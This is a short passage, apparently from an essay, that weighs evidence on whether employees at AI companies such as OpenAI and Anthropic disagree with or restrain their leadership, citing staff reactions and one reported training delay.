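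The best evidence for critics who fear too much agreement inside AI companies is how quickly OpenAI's employees took Altman's side, along with Vendrov's account of talking himself out of his doubts. The doubts that Mills reports count against this view, because they show plenty of disagreement inside Anthropic. But there is no well-documented case of Anthropic's staff stopping something its leaders wanted to do. Such cases may exist in private. If engineers caused the recent delay in training, for example, the company has not said so.
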